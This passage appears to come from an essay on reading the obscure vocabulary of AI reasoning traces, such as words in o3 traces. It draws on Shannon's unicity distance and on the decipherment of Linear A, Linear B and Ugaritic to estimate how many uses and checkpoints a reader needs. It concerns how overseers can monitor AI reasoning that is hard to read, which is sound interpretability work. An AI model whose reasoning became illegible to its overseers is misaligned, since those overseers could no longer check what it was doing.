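The value of a fluent translation as evidence depends on how often the translator would produce one from nonsense. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the translator writes a coherent paragraph for 98% of meaningful passages and 95% of meaningless ones. A coherent paragraph then raises the odds that the passage meant something by a factor of only 0.98 / 0.95, or about 1.03. If the probability was 50% before, it rises to just under 51%.

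Several models can agree on a translation and still be wrong, because they may all fill the gaps with the same plausible guess. The surrounding plain English may also be enough for them to produce a sensible paragraph without correctly interpreting the strange words.

A better test would mix real passages with decoys that keep the plain English but swap the strange words between traces. One model translates all of them without being told which are real. A second model is given only the translations and predicts something that can be checked, such as which file the model that wrote the trace opened next. If its predictions are no better for the real passages than for the decoys, the test provides no evidence that the translations captured the meaning of the strange words.

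## How much text is needed, and how long its meanings must hold

The sixth condition is that a word has enough uses to test a gloss on fresh traces, and that it means the same thing in all of them. Cryptographers have a formula for how much coded text is enough, and its assumptions help explain why some ancient scripts are still unread.

### Shannon's unicity distance

In 1949 the American mathematician Claude Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, estimated the length of coded text beyond which only one solution is expected to fit. He called this length the unicity distance:

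N = H(K) / D

H(K) is the uncertainty about the key. If all keys are equally likely, it is the logarithm of the number of keys. D is the redundancy of the language, which measures how much its patterns restrict each letter. In English, for example, a *u* after a *q* adds almost no information, because the reader can predict it.

Take a cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another one throughout a message. There are 26! possible keys, and the base-2 logarithm of 26! is about 88, so it would take 88 yes-or-no answers, or bits, to pick out the right one. If all letters were equally likely, each would carry log₂ 26 = 4.7 bits. English carries about 1.5 bits per letter, which leaves a redundancy of 3.2:

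88 / 3.2 ≈ 28 letters

Shannon used slightly different figures and got about 27 letters. He reported that in practice a 30-letter message nearly always has one solution, while it's usually easy to find several for a 20-letter message.

A script with more signs has a larger key. Suppose a scholar knew the 87 syllables of Linear B but not which sign stood for which syllable. There would be 87! possible keys, or about 440 bits. If the redundancy were again 3.2 bits per sign, which is half the maximum for 87 signs, about 140 signs of text would be enough.

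A handful of tablets could supply that many, yet scholars failed to read Linear B for half a century, partly because of the labour involved. A machine that tried a million keys a second would need trillions of years to solve even the 26-letter cipher by brute force. Codebreakers succeed because they can test part of a key at a time. Shannon calculated that counting how often each letter appears in a 200-letter message removes almost half of the uncertainty.

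A more important reason is that the formula assumes that the reader knows the language and that the code stays the same. Someone who doesn't know the language can't tell which solution makes sense, so the language's redundancy doesn't help them.

Redundancy also depends on how people write. Shannon estimated that removing the vowels from a message before encrypting it would cut the redundancy to a third or a quarter, so a codebreaker would need three or four times as much text. Clipped notes in a reasoning trace probably also reduce redundancy and increase the amount of text needed to interpret them.

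### A long text with many solutions

A 2024 proposal to read the Indus script as Sanskrit relied partly on a unicity-distance argument. Raghavendra tested that kind of reading on SIGIL, the invented emblem system whose signs have no sounds. One version had roughly 400 signs, each free to take any of 49 values, which gives a key of about 2,250 bits. If redundancy is half the maximum, a text of about 800 signs should be enough to rule out false solutions, and SIGIL's corpus has 13,717.

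Raghavendra's program still produced false solutions. It derived six keys from six random resamples of the corpus. Each key divided more than 93% of the texts into Sanskrit words, but the six keys matched on only 9.3% of the sign values.

The estimate of 800 signs was too low because the program used much less redundancy than real Sanskrit has. It only checked that each short text could be divided into dictionary words, adding vowels and endings to make them fit, and didn't check that the words made sense together. D in Shannon's formula therefore has to be the redundancy the test actually uses.

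Testing on held-out texts did not expose the problem either. Under these loose rules, the share of readable texts fell only from 97% to 93% on texts the program hadn't used to find the key. Disagreement between keys was a better warning, and researchers could likewise compare glosses worked out from different random samples of traces.

### Why Linear A remains unread

The Minoans of Crete used Linear A, the parent script of Linear B, from about 1800 to 1450 BC. About 1,400 inscriptions survive, containing some 7,400 signs, more than fifty times the 140 calculated above. Scholars can also give most of the syllable signs approximate sounds, because many of them reappear in Linear B. For this reason, *A Systematic Review of Computational Approaches to Deciphering Bronze Age Aegean and Cypriot Scripts* (Braović, Krstinić et al., 2024) places Linear A with Gelb's cases of a known script and an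 unknown language.

Elizabeth Barber, an archaeologist and linguist, worked out in her 1974 book *Archaeological Decipherment* how much text a provable decipherment needs for each type of script. In a comment that became Language Log's *Decipherment of Linear A* (2023), she says that Linear A still has too little text if its language is unrelated to any known one, and barely enough if scholars do know something about the language.

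She thinks there is also too little text if the language works like Semitic ones. In Arabic, *kataba* means "he wrote" and *kitab* means "book", and both share the consonants *k-t-b*. A syllabary would begin one with *ka* and the other with *ki*, so a reader who didn't know the sounds would see two unrelated signs and need many more examples to discover the connection.

The length of each inscription matters as well as the total number of signs. The inscriptions average about five signs, whereas Shannon's figure for the redundancy of English depends on patterns that extend over about eight letters. Many short texts therefore restrict the possible readings less than one long text with the same number of signs.

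Barber concludes that below her threshold nobody can prove or disprove a decipherment. Her claim about disproof is a little too strong. Linear A scribes wrote *ku-ro* before the sum at the end of a list, so a decipherment that translated it as "sheep" would be wrong. But a careful author can avoid such obvious mistakes and still be wrong about everything else.

### Signs that are too rare to read

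Even in a deciphered script, some signs may be too rare to read. By his 1952 broadcast, Ventris had given sounds to about two-thirds of the Linear B signs. Judson reports in *The Undeciphered Signs of Linear B* that almost seventy years later, the sounds of nearly one-sixth were still uncertain or unknown, often because so few examples survive.

Shannon's formula applies to the key as a whole, so it doesn't show whether the value of each sign can be determined. Keys that differ only in the value of a letter missing from the text produce the same message, so a reader can be certain of the message while part of the key is still unknown. A sign that occurs twice, both times in unfamiliar names, is nearly as hard to determine as one that never occurs.

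Judson narrows the possibilities by studying the rest of the system. She looks at which kinds of syllable already have signs, and whether scribes inherited a sign from Linear A or invented it for Linear B. This usually produces a list of likely values instead of a single answer. A researcher who has only two uses of a strange reasoning word has no such system to study.

### What decipherment algorithms receive in advance

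Computer programs have reproduced parts of several decipherments, with a lot of help. In *A Statistical Model for Lost Language Decipherment* (2010), Snyder, Barzilay and Knight gave a program texts in Ugaritic, an ancient Semitic language that scholars could already read, and texts in Hebrew, a close relative. The Hebrew texts were not translations of the Ugaritic ones. The program looked for regular correspondences between letters and for matching stems and endings, then used these to find cognates, words in related languages that descend from the same original.

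*Neural Decipherment via Minimum-Cost Flow* (Luo, Cao and Barzilay, 2019) used a neural network to learn how the characters of one language correspond to those of another. The method built in known patterns of language change and matched the two vocabularies as a whole, looking for the set of pairings with the lowest total cost. It improved on earlier results for Ugaritic by 5.5 percentage points and also matched Linear B with Greek, which Ventris had needed years to identify as the script's language.

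*ALICE* (2025) addresses a problem closer to Shannon's. It presents a network that solves substitution ciphers and tests it on a page of the Borg cipher, a seventeenth-century book in encrypted Latin. The network was not told the page's language, but it had trained on text in several languages, and the page was about nine times as long as Shannon's minimum for English.

Algorithms have been less successful where no close relative is available. MIT researchers built one that ranks possible relatives of a lost language. According to Freethink's *Bringing lost languages back to life with AI*, it chose the right ones for Ugaritic and Gothic. The researchers then tried it on Iberian, an ancient language of Spain whose script scholars can mostly read. Basque came closer than several other candidates, but not close enough to count as a relative. *Curation of a Palaeohispanic Dataset for Machine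 Learning* (2026) describes a similar 2021 comparison as inconclusive.

In June 2026 Tom Di Mino, an AI engineer and amateur linguist, announced that he had deciphered Linear A as an extinct Semitic language. He first guessed that one word in a prayer formula came from a Semitic root meaning "to dwell". According to an article by a doctoral researcher at Dublin City University, republished by Stuff, Di Mino used AI-written programs to organise the texts and made the comparisons with Semitic inscriptions himself.

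| Text | Given in advance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ugaritic (Snyder and colleagues) | Hebrew texts | 29 of 30 letters matched; correct cognate for 60% of the words that have one in Hebrew |
| Linear B (Luo and colleagues) | Greek vocabulary and patterns of language change | 67.3% of cognates translated correctly |
| Encrypted Latin (*ALICE*) | Training text in several languages | 2.8% error on 256 letters |
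| Iberian (MIT) | Several candidate languages, including Basque | No close relative found |
| Linear A (Di Mino) | Sound values from Linear B and ancient Semitic inscriptions | Values for 40 signs and a list of 408 words, unconfirmed |

The percentages for Ugaritic and Linear B leave out words that have no cognate, so they overstate how much of a text the programs could translate.

Di Mino's word list has about one entry for every eighteen signs of surviving text, so he had many choices and little text to check them against. Barber also includes a Semitic language among the cases in which the corpus is too small. AI Clambake's *AI Engineer Claims to Have Cracked Linear A* (2026), whose writer knows Di Mino, reported that experts at Rutgers and Cambridge were reviewing the work. Unless they find evidence from outside the inscriptions, Linear A should still count as undeciphered.

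Scholars can already read the Etruscan script, so there is no key left to find. The Dublin researcher reports no breakthrough on Etruscan vocabulary comparable to the one Di Mino announced, and doubts that AI can infer meanings from patterns of use without an anchor.

The decipherment programs for Ugaritic and Linear B depend on words that have changed form in regular ways but kept similar meanings. English is an extremely close relative of the language in reasoning traces, but words like "vantage" have kept their form there and changed their meaning.

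### How many uses a strange word needs

Shannon applied his formula to ciphers, which replace letters, not to codes, which replace whole words. Each strange word in a trace is more like a code word with its own small key, but a rough version of the calculation is still useful.

As an invented example, suppose a word could have any of 20,000 plain-English glosses. The uncertainty is log₂ 20,000, or 14.3 bits. If each use supplies half a bit of evidence on average, a reader needs about 29 uses. A context that fits two glosses equally well does not help a reader choose between them, however often it occurs.

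In practice a reader should collect more. Schoen loosely estimates that only a third of the uses in o3 mean anything. At that rate, a reader who starts with 200 uses and sets half of the meaningful ones aside for testing has about 33 to work from.

If the word appears once in every 50,000 tokens and a trace averages 10,000 tokens, there is one use in every five traces. Collecting 200 uses takes 1,000 traces, or ten million tokens. A company can easily generate that much text, which is far more than any student of Linear A can hope to have.

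Now suppose the 1,000 traces come from ten checkpoints, 100 from each, and the word changes meaning after the sixth. The reader still has 200 uses, but 120 have the old meaning and 80 have the new one.

| | Old meaning | New meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Uses collected | 120 | 80 |
| Meaningful uses left after setting half aside | 20 | 13 |
| Evidence | 10 bits | 6.7 bits |
| Glosses still possible, out of 20,000 | about 20 | about 200 |

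There is no longer enough evidence to settle either meaning. A reader who doesn't know about the change may be worse off, because the best single gloss will fit 60% of the meaningful uses and the rest will look like noise. Testing the gloss on randomly chosen held-out traces won't reveal the mistake, since the gloss will fit 60% of the same mixture there too. Holding out whole checkpoints is better, because a gloss based on the first six would fail completely on the last four, and the reader would know that something had changed.

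The reader can then generate 1,000 new traces from the sixth checkpoint and another 1,000 from the seventh, because a saved checkpoint doesn't change, however quickly the model was changing when the developer saved it. If the developer has deleted a checkpoint, the reader has only the traces already collected from it, as a decipherer of an ancient script has only the surviving texts.

### A code that never settles

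Shannon's theory also shows when a changing code becomes impossible to read. Suppose that each new letter brings r bits of new uncertainty about the key. After N letters the total uncertainty is H(K) + rN, and the redundancy has removed DN of it. Only one solution is left when the two are equal, so

N = H(K) / (D − r)

If the simple cipher changed gradually at 1.6 bits per letter, a codebreaker would need 55 letters instead of 28. If it changed at 3.2 bits or more, no amount of text would be enough. Switching to a completely new alphabet every 20 letters would add 88/20 = 4.4 bits per letter, which is over the 3.2-bit limit.

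Drift between checkpoints is nowhere near this fast, because a model can produce millions of tokens at each checkpoint. A word that takes on a temporary sense in a single trace is a harder case. More traces won't help if each gives the word a different sense. Researchers could instead cut the trace soon after the sense is established and have the model continue from there a hundred times. The continuations should provide more uses of the word in the same sense, as long as the earlier text fixed that sense.

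### Aligning one stage with the next

Linguists have a similar problem with old books. "Broadcast" used to mean scattering seed, and a single set of word vectors for three centuries of English would blur that meaning with the modern one. Linguists often make separate vectors for each period and then line them up.

The lining up is necessary because vectors from separate calculations can point in different directions even when the words' meanings haven't changed. If a is a word's vector in the earlier period and b its vector in the later one, the method finds the rotation Q that makes

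Σ ‖Qa − b‖²

as small as possible, summed over all the words the two periods share. Most words keep their meanings, so they determine the rotation. A word that still ends up far from its later position has probably changed.

An invented example with two-number vectors shows how this would work for two checkpoints.

| | Earlier checkpoint | After rotation | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| view | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
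| record | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| vantage | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |

A quarter turn brings "view" and "record" to their later positions, but not "vantage", which used to match "view" and now matches "record". Without the rotation, all three words would seem to have changed meaning.

Traces suit this method in one respect, because most of their words are ordinary English and should keep their meanings. Researchers can also give every checkpoint the same tasks, so that a change of subject isn't mistaken for a change of meaning.

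The method is least reliable for rare words, because a vector based on a few uses can move a long way by chance. This seriously limits its use for a word like "watchers", which o3's early checkpoints seldom used. Researchers can estimate how much movement is due to chance by splitting the traces from a single checkpoint into two random halves and aligning them. Any movement between the halves is noise, and a change between checkpoints needs to be clearly larger than that to count as a change in meaning.

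Alignment also fails if too many words change together. The rotation will then partly fit the changed words, and stable words may seem to have moved. A passage almost entirely of strange words may contain nothing stable to align.

The checkpoints must also be close enough together. Suppose strange words change meaning at random and keep each meaning for an average of 500 training steps. The chance that a word keeps its meaning for t steps is e^(−t/500), which is 82% for 100 steps but only 14% for 1,000. With twenty strange words and a checkpoint every 100 steps, about sixteen would keep their meanings from one checkpoint to the next and could help explain the other four. With a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, only about three would keep their meanings.

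A simpler check is to see whether a tool made for one stage still works on the next. *Attention-Augmented LSTMs for Automatic Homophonic Ciphertext Decipherment* (2026) describes a network that solves historical ciphers in which several signs can stand for one letter. The network was accurate on messages that used keys from its training pool but failed on messages that used other keys. The paper suggests using such a network to find out whether a newly discovered message shares a known key. Similarly, if a program trained to replace one checkpoint's strange words with plain English is suddenly less accurate on a later checkpoint, the vocabulary has probably changed, although a change in the tasks could also lower its accuracy.

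### Slow change and dated texts

Champollion could use the sign for *s* from Ptolemy's name to help read Ramesses's name because the sign had kept its sound for more than a thousand years. Egyptians used hieroglyphs for about 3,500 years, and scribes went on writing an old form of the language in formal texts long after everyday speech had changed. But under Greek and Roman rule, priests expanded the script from under a thousand signs to several thousand, and readers of late temple inscriptions have to learn many sign values that don't apply to earlier texts.

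Maya writing was stable enough that the syllables in Landa's sixteenth-century list can be used to read inscriptions carved eight or nine hundred years earlier. Many monuments carry a date in a calendar that counts days from a fixed starting point, so scholars can put the monuments in order and see when a spelling changed. Egyptian scribes often gave the year of a king's reign, which also helps scholars put texts in order, but less precisely.

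Linear B tablets rarely offer such help, but tablets preserved by the same fire date from about the same time, much like traces from one checkpoint. Clerks wrote on unbaked clay that they could reuse, and most of the tablets that survive were in a building when it burned down. Where the dates are less clear, as at Knossos, scholars have tried to put groups of tablets in order by the shapes of their signs. Judson found that the assumptions behind this method don't match how the script developed.

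If the developer has recorded which checkpoint wrote a trace, nobody needs to date the trace by its style. But published excerpts don't always name the checkpoint, and for o3 it matters whether a trace comes from before or after safety training. Without the checkpoint, a reader can't tell whether two uses of "illusions" come from the same stage in the vocabulary's development.
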